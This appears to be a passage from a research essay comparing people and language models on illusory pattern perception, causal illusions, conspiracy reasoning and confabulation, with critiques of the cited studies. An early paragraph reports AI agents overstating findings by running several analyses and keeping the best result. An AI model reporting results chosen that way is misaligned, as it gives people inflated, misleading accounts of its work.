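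Terra's answers also depended on what it was told to expect. In a separate set of samples, most with a real signal, it claimed success in 68%. Telling it that earlier research had found a real signal raised this to 87%, and telling it that success was very unlikely lowered it to 34%. The strong-prior account of human perception predicts a shift in this direction. But it is reasonable to take earlier research into account, so the shift is a fault only if it is too large. The optimistic sentence also increased false alarms.

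An agent can also report false findings without misreading any result, by trying several analyses and keeping the best. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, gave eleven models data from randomised experiments with no true effect. Over ten rounds, each model could see its result and revise its analysis. The models reported a significant effect in 11.1% of experiments, when chance alone should produce 5%. The rate was 7.5% for their first analyses and 6.8% when they had to commit to each analysis before seeing the data. Human researchers inflate their findings in the same way, but any procedure that picks the best of several results would do so too.

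Agents can also be too cautious. In *BioDSA-1K* (2025), agents tested stated hypotheses against biomedical data and generally missed true findings more often than they reported false ones. For example, on studies of biomarkers, an agent based on GPT-4o had an error rate of 16.4% for missed findings and 9.0% for false ones. The task may explain the difference, because a request to check a hypothesis leaves both answers open, while a request for a forecasting model or a number rule implies that there is something to find.

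### More statements, better group?

Mai and colleagues compared nine models with people on three tasks, using about 100 people per task and about 100 answers per model. In the first, participants read 39 statements about animals from two groups, such as one about a squirrel sharing his winter nuts with an elderly turtle, and chose which group their teammate should come from. The larger group had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller group had 9 and 4. The second task was similar, with 16 good and 8 bad reports about one company and 8 and 4 about another. Since the proportions match, Mai and colleagues treat an even split as neutral. The third task asked how strongly two events in a story were connected, on a scale from 1 to 7.

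| | Chose smaller group | Chose smaller company | Connection between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
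| Average of models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

The models favoured the larger group far more than people did. But is that an illusion? Suppose a chooser knows nothing about the groups and starts out treating every rate of good behaviour as equally likely. After g good acts and b bad ones, the best estimate of a group's rate is (g + 1) ÷ (g + b + 2). That gives:

larger group: 19 ÷ 28 = 0.679

smaller group: 10 ÷ 15 = 0.667

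The smaller group's estimate stays nearer to 50% because there is less evidence to move it. The larger group is therefore a slightly better bet, and someone who has to choose should pick it every time, so a difference of one percentage point can produce a unanimous vote. The right answer also depends on the starting assumption. Someone who expects nearly all animals to behave well should prefer the smaller group, because it provides less evidence against that expectation.

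Mai and colleagues partly answered this objection with a control on four of the models. In the control, the larger group had a lower rate of good acts, with 16 good and 8 bad, compared with 9 good and 4 bad in the smaller group. The same formula now gives 0.654 for the larger group and 0.667 for the smaller one, so the smaller group is the better choice. The models still chose it only 22% to 35% of the time.

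That result rules out only the simplest defence of the models. The formula in effect adds one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act to each group's record. A chooser with a firmer initial belief in a 50% rate might add three of each, which puts the larger group slightly ahead, at 0.633 to 0.632. It can also be sensible to avoid the group one knows less about, and the instructions said there was no right or wrong answer.

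Some of the preference was unrelated to size. When both groups had 13 statements and the same rate, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 chose the group that had been smaller in the main test only 37% and 41% of the time, respectively. When the other group was larger but worse, GPT-5.2 chose the smaller group 31% of the time. If each figure is based on 100 answers, the drop from 41% could easily be due to chance. In the company task, the corresponding drops were only 2 to 8 points for all four models.

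More convincingly, doubling the number of statements about a group influenced each model's choice more than a 15-point difference in the rate of good behaviour. When the groups were equal in size but one had 9 good acts and 4 bad while the other had 7 and 6, the four models chose the better group 61% to 80% of the time. When the rates were equal but one group was twice as large, they chose the larger group 68% to 95% of the time. Giving size more weight than behaviour is hard to justify if the choice is meant to be based on behaviour.

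People, however, chose almost evenly between the animal groups and only modestly favoured the larger company. So on this task the models make an error that people mostly don't, which is evidence against the behaviour being the same.

### Pills that do nothing

The correct answer is clearer in a test of cause and effect. If 40 of 100 patients who take a pill recover, and so do 40 of 100 who don't, there is no evidence in these figures that the pill works. People often believe that it does anyway, an error psychologists call a causal illusion.

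In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 such cases, each listing 20 to 100 patients, and asked three models to rate the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o-mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini never gave a zero, and even Gemini gave one in only about a fifth of cases.

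An average of 76 for a useless pill is a serious error. The lower scores are harder to interpret, because the models may avoid the ends of a scale, and avoiding zero on this one would look like an illusion. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the lack of human participants. They also didn't include any treatments that worked, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the models failed to detect that the recovery rates were equal or detected it and gave a positive rating anyway. All three models are at least two years old.

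### Suspicious coincidences

The stories in Mai and colleagues' third task resemble the events that conspiracy theories are built on. In one, an employee's boss and a coworker suddenly exchange many more emails the day before the employee is refused a promotion. In the other, the families of three rival construction-company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices sharply. Mai and colleagues treat a rating of 4, labeled "uncertain" on the scale, as neutral and count any higher rating as illusory pattern perception.

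The midpoint is a questionable baseline because these stories are not noise. Three rivals are more likely to meet and then raise prices together if they are fixing prices than if they are not. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of price-fixing at 20%, and the events are four times as likely if it is happening. The chance rises to 50%, which fits a rating of 4. If the events are twelve times as likely, it rises to 75%, and a 5 or 6 is reasonable. With a lower starting estimate, even a 4 would be too high.

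The models' average was about one point higher than people's, so the models were more suspicious than people. This comparison doesn't depend on the midpoint, but it also doesn't show that people's level of suspicion is right.

Four models read control versions of the stories. When the timing was evidence against a connection, for example because the promotion decision came before the emails, their average ratings fell to between 2.55 and 2.67. When the story included direct proof, such as records that the owners had agreed on the price rise during their stay, the ratings rose to between 6.61 and 6.98. So the models do respond to evidence. But GPT-5.2 gave 6.24 to the original stories and 6.98 to those with proof. It rated suggestive timing almost as highly as a documented agreement, which is too high.

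Eight new stories, on topics such as scholarships and insurance claims, produced similar results. Across all ten stories, the four models averaged between 4.54 and 6.17, so they are not just reacting to the two stories that psychologists have used since 2008. But the new stories also all feature suspicious timing, so they test how readily a model infers a plot from hints, not whether it sees one in unrelated events.

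### Reminders and steering

Asking the models to think step by step reduced the effects but didn't remove them. On average, the models went from choosing the smaller group 31 percentage points less often than people to choosing it 20 points less often. For the companies, the gap narrowed from 9 points to 6. The models' conspiracy ratings went from 24% higher than people's to 11% higher.

Mai and colleagues also gave three small open models much more explicit reminders. For the first two tasks, the reminder told the model to label each statement, calculate the proportion of positive ones and ignore the totals, and it included an example in which two groups of different sizes came out equal. DeepSeek's choice of the smaller animal group rose from 28% to 50%, but Llama's rose only from 17% to 25% and Gemma's from 11% to 24%. Either these models couldn't do the count reliably or they didn't use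 it. For the stories, the reminder asked for alternative explanations and warned against overconfidence. Ratings fell by 17% to 26%, but the warning was itself a strong hint to give a lower number.

Mai and colleagues compared the models' internal features with and without the reminder. In the conspiracy task, features for analysis and causal reasoning were more active with the reminder, and those for details of the story were less active. A neutral reminder of about the same length didn't produce this change. In the animal task, features for good behaviour were more than twice as active as those for bad behaviour, which they link to an impression formed from frequency. But the text contained 27 good acts and 12 bad ones, a ratio of 2.25, so a model that represented every statement accurately could show the same imbalance.

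Mai and colleagues then steered the models without giving them the reminder. While each model wrote, they took the ten features that the reminder had changed most and pushed them in the same direction. Llama chose the smaller group 35% of the time, up from 17%, and its conspiracy rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48. DeepSeek and Gemma also chose the smaller group more often, and their conspiracy ratings fell.

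The controls, which used only Llama, weaken the case for these particular features. Pushing ten randomly chosen features in the directions the reminder had moved them raised the choice of the smaller group to 29%, which is two thirds of the full effect, and produced over 40% of the effect on the conspiracy rating. A completely random push had almost no effect. Pushing the ten selected features the opposite way should have strengthened the illusion if they controlled it, but the choices and ratings barely changed, and many of the answers became unusable. Most likely, steering partly recreates the general effect of the reminder rather than isolating a mechanism for seeing patterns.

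### Concepts in scrambled input

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) fed 1.3 million images of random static to CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures with captions. They trained sparse autoencoders to find features in CLIP's internal activity, then checked which of 50,000 ordinary photographs activated each feature most. Many features corresponded to recognisable things, such as elephants, jack-o'-lanterns and cats' faces in the last layer. For some features, adding the feature's direction to CLIP's internal activity made CLIP give that feature's label to all 32 photographs of other things.

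So static produces activity along directions that CLIP also uses for elephants and cats. Illusory pattern perception requires a report, though, and this activity is not a report of an elephant. The concepts may also be partly a product of the method. When Suresh and colleagues trained a second set of autoencoders from a different random start, only 14% of the concepts in CLIP's middle layers appeared in both sets. They interpret this as the model exploring many concepts in those layers, but the autoencoders could also have been dividing up the activity arbitrarily.

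Next, they scrambled ordinary text and images and counted the active features, using autoencoders they had trained on normal material. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the average number of active features in layer 9 rose from 68 to 149 when the words were in random order, but only to 71 when the text was shuffled in blocks of 30 words. In CLIP, cutting pictures into small squares and shuffling them raised the count in layer 6 from 966 to 1,004 (about 4%) and changed it by less than 1% in every other layer. The effect is large for text and small for images, although the two results look similar on a graph of extra features.

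The increase could also be an artifact of the autoencoder rather than a sign that the model treats nonsense as meaningful. An autoencoder learns to describe the model's usual activity with few features. It may need many more to describe unfamiliar activity, just as someone who doesn't know the word "giraffe" needs a whole sentence to describe one.

The study also found that even for ordinary, unscrambled photographs, the number of active features in CLIP's layer 6 helped to predict which ones CLIP would mislabel. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled photograph, the count would pick out the mislabelled one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But unusual photographs may both need more features and be harder to label, so this result doesn't rule out the objection. A better test would be to train an autoencoder on scrambled text as well and see whether the increase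 disappears.

The last experiment linked features to false statements. Gemma 2B, another small language model, summarised 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). The features active while Gemma read an article explained 27% of the variation in these scores (R² = 0.271) on articles the researchers had held back for testing. This is a useful warning signal because it is available before the model writes anything, but it could reflect the difficulty of the article more than any tendency to invent.

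Suresh and colleagues then suppressed the ten most predictive features. Among the quarter of summaries with the worst scores, the average fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the worst results in a set tend to move closer to the average after any change. They don't report suppressing ten random features, which would have shown how much. In the steering experiment by Mai and colleagues, random features accounted for a good part of the effect. The new summaries could also be less informative. One of the original summaries had invented a completion date for a review of elderly care in Wales, but with the features suppressed, Gemma wrote only that the passage was about the review. Scores could therefore improve because Gemma made fewer claims, even if it was no better at telling which claims the text supported.

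### Copied from people, or learned separately?

CLIP probably mistook static for an elephant because nearly every image in its training showed something, so training did little to develop a state for "nothing here". It is unlikely to have inherited the mistake from the people who wrote its captions, since people don't describe static as an elephant. Number puzzles in books and exams nearly always have a solution too. A model trained on them would probably be biased towards finding a rule, just as people in Müller and Hartmann's experiment made more false alarms when most of the images contained a face or house.

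The study of useless pills supports the same conclusion. Carro and colleagues expected models to pick up biases that language reflects, but not biases such as causal illusions, which people usually learn only from experience. Yet the models rated the treatments as effective. Some of the treatments had invented names, such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder", and the models rated these no lower than real drugs. The models can't have read that Glimber medicine works, but they could have learned from medical writing to rate named treatments as effective, because the treatments named there usually have some effect.

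That possibility means inheritance could still explain the errors of all the language models here, even though those errors occur on new material and shift with what the prompt leads the models to expect. None of these studies changed the rewards while keeping the training text fixed, which would help to distinguish inheritance from convergence.

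## Why do conspiracy theories survive contrary evidence?

Seeing patterns in noise predicts conspiracy belief only weakly, and it doesn't explain why people keep believing a conspiracy theory despite contrary evidence. Part of the explanation is that evidence always tests a theory together with assumptions about who is telling the truth, so a believer can drop one of those assumptions instead of the theory. This can be logical, but the reasoning goes wrong when believers need more and more assumptions, or adopt them only after seeing the evidence.

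### Believing many theories at once

In *Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, Goertzel (1994) surveyed 348 residents of southwestern New Jersey about ten conspiracy theories. Most thought several were at least probably true, and people who believed one were more likely to believe others. Goertzel suggested that these beliefs form a "monological" system, in which each one serves as evidence for the rest. For example, a believer might reason that a government that could secretly kill a president could also fake a moon landing. In such a system, a plot eventually becomes the default explanation for any event.

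Belief in one conspiracy theory can go with belief in another that contradicts it, even though neither theory can support the other. *Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) reported this pattern in two groups of students. Among 137 British students, those who agreed more strongly that business enemies of her companion's family had killed Princess Diana also agreed more strongly that she had faked her own death (r = .25). Among another 102 students, those who more strongly believed that Osama bin Laden was already dead before US forces raided his compound also more strongly believed that he was still alive (r = .21). The second correlation disappeared when the researchers controlled for suspicion that the US government was hiding something about the raid. They concluded that a general belief in official deception supports both theories.

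Very few of the students can have believed that Diana had faked her death, since their average agreement was only 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Other researchers still often cited this work as proof that conspiracy theorists believe flat contradictions, a claim that Hagen (2018) called unfounded in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*.

An example shows how the correlation can arise without anyone believing both theories. Suppose that 80 of 100 people think Diana died in an accident and rate both the murder theory and the faked-death theory 1 out of 5. Ten people are convinced she was murdered, so they rate murder 5 and the faked death 2, and another ten do the reverse. The correlation across all 100 people is .38, but among the 20 who reject the accident, those who believe more in one theory believe less in the other.

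Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, found much the same in real data. Their four studies covered 7,641 people in the UK, the Netherlands and the United States, and 28 pairs of contradictory theories. Overall, belief in the two theories in a pair correlated at .40. The correlation was .43 among people who accepted the official account, but −.13 among those who rejected it, and −.25 in that group when the theories disagreed about whether someone was dead or alive. In one exception, among Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change, belief that humans don't cause it correlated positively with belief that it isn't happening (r = .33).

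These results undermine the claim about contradictions but not Wood and colleagues' explanation. In the British and American studies, people who rejected an official account gave every alternative a higher average rating than people who accepted it did. This is reasonable because if someone's confidence in the accident falls from 90% to 40%, the lost 50 percentage points have to go to other explanations, and several can gain at once.

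Goertzel's idea that conspiracy beliefs reinforce one another has less support. Van Prooijen and colleagues point out that even the correlation between beliefs in compatible theories may come largely from people who reject both. If so, believing one conspiracy theory raises the chance of believing another by less than researchers have assumed.

### Explaining too much

Conspiracy theories also appeal to people because they seem to explain so much. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, use probability theory to separate the qualities that people value in an explanation. In simplified form:

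support for an explanation = fit to each fact separately × co-explanation × prior plausibility

Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation predicts the facts together than separately. It equals the probability of all the facts together under that explanation, divided by the product of their individual probabilities under it. An explanation that generally links facts in this way is unifying.

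Suppose a bridge collapsed the day after a minister cancelled a trip and in the same month that its inspector retired. Without a plot, say the cancellation had a 5% chance and the retirement a 2% chance. If officials planned the collapse, say each had a 20% chance, and both together had a 15% chance because the plotters would warn both people.

| | No plot | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to each fact separately | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
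| Co-explanation | 1 | 0.15 ÷ 0.04 = 3.75 |
| Probability of both facts | 0.001 | 0.15 |

The facts are 150 times more likely if officials plotted the collapse than if it was an accident. But if officials plan only one bridge collapse in 100,000, the odds are still about 670 to 1 against a plot. Someone who judges the theory only by how well it connects the facts will miss this. The figure of 150 is also too high if the theorist searched hundreds of officials' diaries, because such a search would turn up some coincidence after any disaster.

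Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists give too much weight to co-explanation, which is how well an explanation ties different facts together, and too little to simplicity. A conspiracy theory seems simple because one plot accounts for everything, but the plot requires many hidden meetings and motives. This is plausible, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how believers weigh these qualities. They also cite an experiment that is evidence against a general preference for unifying explanations. When asked why a woman painted her nails in the shower, people tended to prefer the explanation that she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug, even though the alternative, that she was obsessive-compulsive, would have explained much more of her behaviour.

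In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) emphasises "errant data", meaning facts that the official account omits or that seem to contradict it. His main example is the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The official account didn't explain early news reports that the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) had received a warning. Timothy McVeigh, the convicted bomber, drove away in a car without license plates, which seems odd for someone who could plan such an attack. One popular theory, that the ATF knew of the plot, failed to stop it and framed McVeigh as its leader, explains both.

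Investigators are right to follow up such loose ends, and scientists have made discoveries that way. But Keeley points out that even the best theory shouldn't fit all the data, because some of the data are wrong. He also says that conspiracy theories always explain more than their rivals. This is too generous because, as *Conspiracy Theories* argues, they usually have errant data of their own. Proponents of the ATF theory, for example, have to explain why nobody at the agency ever confessed.

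### The forged records

Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, shows how a belief can survive contrary evidence without any error in reasoning. Suppose a believer is 90% sure that officials planned the bridge collapse. Investigators then publish inspection records that show only ordinary corrosion. If the records are genuine, there was no plot. But the believer already thought that officials who planned a collapse would have an 80% chance of forging the records. It helps to imagine 1,000 cases that match these beliefs:

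| | Before the records | After the records |
|---|---|---|
| Plot, genuine records | 180 | 0 |
| Plot, forged records | 720 | 720 |
| No plot, genuine records | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 |

The records eliminate only the 180 cases in the first row. Belief in the plot falls from 90% to 88% (720 of 820), while belief that the records are forged rises from 72% to 88%. Gershman's formula gives the same result, where g is the chance that the records would be genuine if there had been a plot:

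new belief = old belief × (1 − g) ÷ (1 − g × old belief)

0.9 × 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.88

The new odds of a plot are the old odds times the chance that plotters would have forged the records, so if that chance is 80%, odds of 9 to 1 become 7.2 to 1. Someone who was equally sure of the plot but put the chance of forgery at 5% would end up with odds of 0.45 to 1, which is a belief of 31%. Both people have updated correctly, but they disagree because they trust the records to different degrees.

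The formula assumes that plotters who tampered with the records would certainly have produced records like these. If they were equally likely to have burned the records instead, belief in the plot should fall to 78%. Gershman argues that people tend to expect a few causes that reliably produce their effects, which makes an explanation such as forgery look more certain than it is. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

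A believer can reasonably say that the records were forged only if they have grounds for suspicion that don't depend on what the records show. Someone who trusted the archive until it contradicted the theory, and only then decided that forgery was 80% likely, should have ended up at 31%. During the Watergate scandal, by contrast, people had good reason to discount White House denials, because President Nixon was obstructing the investigation.

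It also helps if the added assumption can be checked. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, and a telescope search found Neptune. One of them, Urbain Le Verrier, later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit. Vulcan doesn't exist, and general relativity eventually explained the orbit. Le Verrier's reasoning was similar both times, but only the first assumption passed the test. Someone who says the records are forged should likewise expect an examination of the ink or a search for copies to show it.

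Finally, adding assumptions to a theory makes it less likely to be true. Suppose five independent bodies, including a court and a foreign engineering firm, also investigate the collapse and find no plot. If each had a 50% chance of joining a cover-up, belief in the plot should fall from 88% to 18%. The believer can avoid this by assuming that the plotters controlled all five, but a plot that large was less likely to begin with and would be harder to keep secret.

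Keeley's main objection to conspiracy theories is that believers have to distrust more and more people. The theory about the Oklahoma City bombing first involved a few ATF agents. When the FBI and the press didn't expose them, believers had to add the FBI and the press to the plot. Keeley doesn't fault conspiracy theories for being impossible to disprove, since real conspirators do plant false evidence.

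Gershman's calculation multiplies the old odds of a plot by the chance of forgery, which can't be more than 1, so innocent-looking records can at best leave belief in the plot unchanged. They would support a plot only if they were more likely with one than without one, for example because they were suspiciously perfect. Keeley therefore goes too far when he says that contrary evidence "can and ought to be construed as supporting" conspiracy theories.

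It is less clear how far people reason this way. In an experiment by Dorfman and colleagues, which Gershman describes, participants acted as prospectors and chose between two mines. In one condition, they knew that a bandit sometimes replaced the gold with rocks, and in another, that a tycoon sometimes replaced the contents with gold. Participants learned less from finding rocks when a bandit might have put them there, as the theory predicts. But they also learned more from good results than from bad ones overall, which might reflect a preference for good news. Gershman considers it unresolved whether people are rational in this way. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks they aren't, and compares how people change their beliefs to a psychological immune system.

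### The cost of extra details

Each assumption added to explain away contrary evidence makes a conspiracy theory as a whole less likely. If ten independent claims are each 90% likely, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%. People often overlook this. In an experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. Many participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

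*Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy* (Brotherton and French, 2014) tested whether conspiracy believers commit this fallacy more often. In the study, 91 members of the public in London read 24 short stories. In one, a man named Josh is about to perfect a device that makes cars far more fuel-efficient. Participants rated the chances that oil executives meet to discuss the invention, that Josh is found dead, and that both happen. Rating the combination as more likely than either part counted as an error.

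People who believed more strongly in conspiracy theories made more errors (r = .37). The half with stronger beliefs averaged 9.7 errors, and the other half averaged 6.6. The correlation was the same for neutral stories, such as one about a pub's beer garden, as for stories that hinted at a conspiracy (both r = .36). In a second study, of 95 psychology students, the correlation was .29.

Careless answers could have inflated the first result. Someone who wrote down random numbers would make about 16 errors in 24 stories and would also score above average on the conspiracy questionnaire, because most people scored below the midpoint. Carelessness is less likely to explain the second study's result, because the average conspiracy score there was close to the midpoint.

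Other researchers disagree about whether the tendency is general. Wabnegger and colleagues, whose study Ellwood (2021) describes in *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a 'conjunction fallacy'*, linked conspiracy belief to errors about coronavirus conspiracies in particular. That could mean people make the error when a story fits what they already believe. *Statistical Bias and Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories* also found a link between conjunction errors and conspiracy belief, but perception of randomness better predicted paranormal belief. This fits Müller and Hartmann's finding that seeing objects in noise was more clearly linked to paranormal belief than to conspiracy mentality.

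If conspiracy believers do tend to make this error, a theory could become more convincing to them as it gains parts. Adding an explanation for missing evidence would then make them more confident in the theory, when it should make them less confident. None of these studies tested this directly, since none followed people as they added to a theory.

### Distrust, motives and belonging

Many psychologists emphasize what people gain from a conspiracy theory more than how they reason about it. PsyPost's *Why do people believe in conspiracy theories* describes three kinds of motive: to understand events, to feel safe, and to maintain a good image of oneself and one's group. On this view, people resist contrary evidence because they would lose something they value if they gave up the theory.

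*The Conspiratorial Mind* (Bowes, Costello and Tasimi, 2023) pooled 170 studies with 158,473 participants. Conspiracy belief correlated most strongly with perceiving danger and threat, relying on intuition, having odd beliefs and experiences, being antagonistic, and acting superior. Bowes told PsyPost that about 90% of the 52 variables analyzed predicted conspiracy belief. But with so many participants, even a trivial correlation can be statistically significant, so this figure is little help in judging which variables matter.

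In the meta-analysis that CREST published, feeling discriminated against accounted for about 29% of the variation in conspiracy belief, compared with about 2% for cognitive biases. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because someone who thinks the authorities mistreat their group is already close to believing in a hostile plot. Laboratory tests of bias are also often unreliable, which lowers their correlations with anything else. Still, grievance predicts conspiracy belief much better than faulty reasoning does.

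Distrust is harder to classify as an emotional or a logical reason for belief. Goertzel found that conspiracy believers trusted other people less, worried more about losing their jobs and were more likely to feel that society had lost its way. Distrust could lead people to conspiracy theories or result from them. In Gershman's calculation, the less someone trusts official records, the less those records should change their mind. A person with bitter experience of officials may therefore reject the evidence for both kinds of reason.

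Groups can also protect a theory. Someone whose friends all believe a theory may lose those friends by rejecting it. Wood and colleagues suggest that people in conspiracy communities may keep their claims vague to avoid conflict, since endorsing one version means denying versions that other members believe. Vague claims are also harder to disprove.

But motives alone don't make a conspiracy theory false. Keeley lists features of the theories he thinks people shouldn't believe, such as opposition to an official account, evil intentions and a reliance on errant data. He then points out that Watergate had all these features, and so did the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund Nicaraguan rebels. So no checklist can separate good conspiracy theories from bad ones before someone looks at the evidence. Keeley's list of popular theories included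 the claim that the US National Security Agency monitored all transatlantic communications. In 2013, documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the agency and its British counterpart were intercepting such communications on a vast scale, though not all of them.

### Which parts could apply to a language model?

The parts of this account that involve only weighing evidence could also apply to a language model, though they may not. The other parts require something to gain or a group to belong to.

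| What protects the belief | What it requires | Could it apply to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| A general expectation of official deception | An assumption that carries over between topics | Yes |
| Too much weight on unification | A way of comparing explanations | Yes |
| Explaining evidence away, as with the forged records | A low estimate of a source's reliability | Yes |
| Conjunction errors | Judging likelihood by how well a story fits | Yes |
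| Distrust based on mistreatment | Personal experience of mistreatment | Only the low estimate of reliability |
| A wish to feel safe or superior | Motives | Not without something that acts as a motive |
| Fear of losing friends or status | Membership of a group | No, though a model could imitate what members write |

The weights a language model learned in training normally stay fixed while people use it, so evidence that changes its answer in one conversation has no effect on the next unless the system stores a record. The model may then repeat a false theory the next day because it has no record of the correction, whereas a person who repeats a theory after being corrected has usually found a way to dismiss the evidence.

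## Do language models favour a coherent story over a true one?

Once a claim or a role is part of a conversation, language models tend to write whatever fits it, even if they would reject the same words elsewhere. There is much less evidence that they generally prefer a coherent story to a true one.

### Are made-up answers better stories?

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues argue that models confabulate for much the same reason people tell stories, to make a coherent whole out of incomplete information. To test this, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories. They then scored how story-like chat replies from three datasets were, using the classifier's estimate of the probability that each reply was a story.

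| Dataset | Who wrote the replies | Hallucinated | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models such as GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT (hallucinated replies) | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The gap is clear only in the two datasets that contain replies by people. In the ChatGPT dataset, it is about a tenth of a standard deviation. The result may therefore reflect how people chat more than how models behave, since someone who adds an anecdote to a reply makes it both more story-like and less supported by the source. Models could have learned that habit from people, but these scores don't show that they did.

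The evidence on coherence is weaker still. Sui and colleagues report that story-like replies scored higher on a separate measure of coherence, but they do not report this for hallucinated replies. The link is also tiny, since a reply that was 0.10 more story-like would score less than 0.01 higher for coherence on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examines 366 first-person anecdotes about her own life that ChatGPT had drafted for her from a template, two example entries and a quotation for each day. An audit against her memoirs, talks and other records confirmed the scene in only 12 of them. Most often, in 227 entries, ChatGPT had put real people, employers or places into an invented scene, and 19 entries contradicted the records. Another language model did most of the checking, and some unconfirmed scenes may have happened. The task also encouraged invention,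 because ChatGPT didn't have the records. When Renze supplied them in a later test, 83% of the scenes still failed.

A model that lacks the facts can't favour the truth over a coherent story. A better test is whether a model goes along with a false story that it could have recognised as false.

### Defending the first answer

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4. When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677, but the product is 9,685. GPT-4 correctly answered no when asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677.

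The researchers wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost always began with "yes" or "no", before writing out any of the steps needed to find the answer. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 17%. The models then supported their wrong answers with false claims. When shown these claims in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

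This resembles the case of Henry, the confabulating patient who defended his first false answer with a second. But Henry's memory was damaged, whereas the models could often have answered the supporting question correctly.

One weakness of the test is that the correct answer to the checking questions was always no, so a model that tended to say no would appear to recognise its own errors. That tendency could explain some of the results for prime numbers, where the models' wrong answer was also "no", but not the results for senators and flights, where the models first said yes and then rejected their own evidence.

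Asking the models to think step by step removed all errors on the senator questions and left error rates of at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still included a false claim that the model could reject when asked about it separately.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, later looked for the same effect in long factual answers from eleven open models, using Claude with web search to check their claims. In the Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in a model about thirteen times larger.

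Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but the same figures show that they make fewer errors:

| Chance that the next claim is unsupported | Smallest Qwen3 model (0.6B) | Larger Qwen3 model (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| After a supported claim | 74% | 29% |
| After an unsupported claim | about 80% | about 50% |

The larger model does better in both rows, but its errors are more clustered, which is a separate problem. Clustering could also arise because some topics are harder than others. Chakrabarti found clustering even within answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but a single answer can also have easy and hard parts.

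To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to steer a weaker one away from risky words after its first unsupported claim. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. The method kept the average disagreement between the two models fixed, so that the weaker one wouldn't simply become more like the stronger one. But the stronger model still determined which words became less likely, so its knowledge may explain part of the improvement.

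### Does reasoning break the chain?

Planting errors is a more direct test. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong.

The more planted errors the history contained, the more often the model added wrongly at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, so starting from a wrong total did not by itself count as an error. Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones, but the planted errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

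Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning corrected the error 64.5% less often, on average, when it was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models had the knowledge to correct themselves but didn't use it.

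Tsui attributes this to ordinary training conversations, which rarely show anyone correcting a mistake midway. In most of the datasets he examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 of them in one and 170 in the other.

However, models spot planted errors more easily than natural ones. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes to them as the user's, they caught only 4% to 11% of them. So commitment to an earlier claim explains some natural errors, but models may lack the knowledge to recognise many of the others.

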